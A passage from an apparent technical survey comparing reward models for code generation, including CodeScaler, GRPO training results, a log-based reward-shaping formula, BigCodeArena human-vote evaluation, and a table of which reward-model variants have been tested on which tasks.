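The 7-billion-parameter reward model then picked the best of 64 programs. With programs from Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over several benchmarks rose from 40.9 for a single answer to 49.3, while a perfect selector would have reached 72.3. With programs from the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the score rose only from 55.2 to 57.8, while a perfect selector would have reached 78.9. The reward model captured about 27% of the available gain in the first case and 11% in the second. Zeng and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models with reinforcement learning,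 and report average gains of 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss but stricter labels. It accepts a program as the chosen answer only if it passes every test, whereas Zeng and colleagues' rule could accept an incorrect program that passes 17 of 20. Zhu and colleagues report that the looser rule gave worse results in both best-of-n selection and policy training. Their programs came from a policy partway through reinforcement learning on 24,000 problems with verified tests, so they ranged widely in quality. They also added programs that solve a different problem as rejected answers.

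They then trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO on the same 24,000 problems, changing only the source of the reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks:

| Reward during training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Automatic tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (general) | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| Zeng and colleagues' code reward model | 33.19 | 38.17 |
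| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

A plain pairwise reward model therefore gave better results than the tests that had supplied its labels. One reason may be that tests give only a pass or a fail. If all eight programs in a GRPO group fail, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing, while a reward model can still give a higher score to the program closest to correct. But the two older reward models also give graded scores and did worse than the tests, so the quality of the training pairs seems to matter more.

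Zhu and colleagues credit two safeguards as well. Code that can't be parsed gets a reward of 0, and valid code gets

R = log( 1 + e^r )

which is always positive. The formula keeps the order of the scores but squeezes the low ones together. Raw scores of 3 and 5 become 3.05 and 5.01, while −5 and −3 become 0.007 and 0.049. The policy therefore gets little direct reward for improving a very poor program, and a poor program scores only slightly above one that doesn't parse.

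The benchmarks in this experiment check only whether programs work. Developers need human votes to judge the qualities that tests miss. *BigCodeArena* (2025) uses about 4,700 such votes to test reward models with and without the results of running the code, such as logs, plots and screenshots of web pages. Adding this context can reduce accuracy. The accuracy of one large model, InternVL3-78B, fell from 57.3% to 46.8% when the results were included.

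A developer could combine the two sources by giving 1 point for passing all the tests and up to 0.1 for learned preference, so that a failing program can never outscore a passing one. However, if every program in a group passes, GRPO's normalisation magnifies the small preference differences that remain. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this.

Any such combination needs a control without the learned part. *ReCode* (2025) adds a learned reward for the model's reasoning process, and its design includes a control policy trained only on the correctness of the outcome and the format.

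### New prompts and new tasks

Good results on new prompts don't guarantee good results on a new task. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler's reward model on one set of programming problems and also used it to train policies on two synthetic sets, KodCode and rStarCoder. Those policies scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than policies rewarded for passing the sets' own tests. This shows transfer only to unseen prompts within one task. Software also generated those tests, which makes them less reliable and easier to beat.

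The result for Skywork's general reward model comes closer to testing transfer between tasks. Training with it raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's code score by about 4 points over no training, while training with the tests as the reward raised it by 12. General preference data can include some code, so this isn't a clean test of an unfamiliar task.

Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler beat existing reward models on RM-Bench by 3.3 points on code and by an average of 2.7 points on general and reasoning tasks. The general and reasoning gain would be impressive if the model had learned only from code, but if it started from a reward model already trained on general preferences, it may have kept that ability. Comparing CodeScaler with its starting checkpoint on the same tasks would show whether the code training produced the gain.

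None of these experiments trains a plain reward model and a variant on the same tasks and then tests both on a task left out of training. A developer could do this by training on three of the four tasks at a time and testing on the fourth, with a model trained on all four for comparison to show how much performance drops without the missing data. Until someone runs this test, a gain on dialogue is weak evidence for a gain on code.

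### Evidence by variant and task

The table covers changes to reward models and rewards, and counts general chat requests as dialogue. "Policy result" means someone trained a policy with the method and tested its answers, whether or not the method helped. Where an entry is marked "No test found", a test may still exist. CodeScaler has no row because it uses the plain pairwise loss. The contrastive loss also has policy results in maths, which has no column.

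| Variant | Question answering | Summarisation | Dialogue | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin or weight for preference strength | No test found | No test found | Policy result | Reward-model result only |
| Weight for reliability, difficulty or relevance | Reward-model result only | No test found | Policy result | Reward-model result only |
| Contrastive loss on representations | No test found | No test found | Policy result | No test found |
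| Contrastive reward | No test found | Policy result | Policy result | No test found |
| Written criteria, rubrics or references | Policy result | Reward-model result only | Policy result | Reward-model result only |
| Models for unrecorded context | Reward-model result only | Reward-model result only | Policy result | No test found |
| Hidden-state regularisation | Reward-model result only | No test found | Policy result | Reward-model result only |
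| MetaRM | No test found | Policy result | Policy result | No test found |
| Length, refusal, toxicity and similarity inputs | No test found | No test found | Reward-model result only | No test found |
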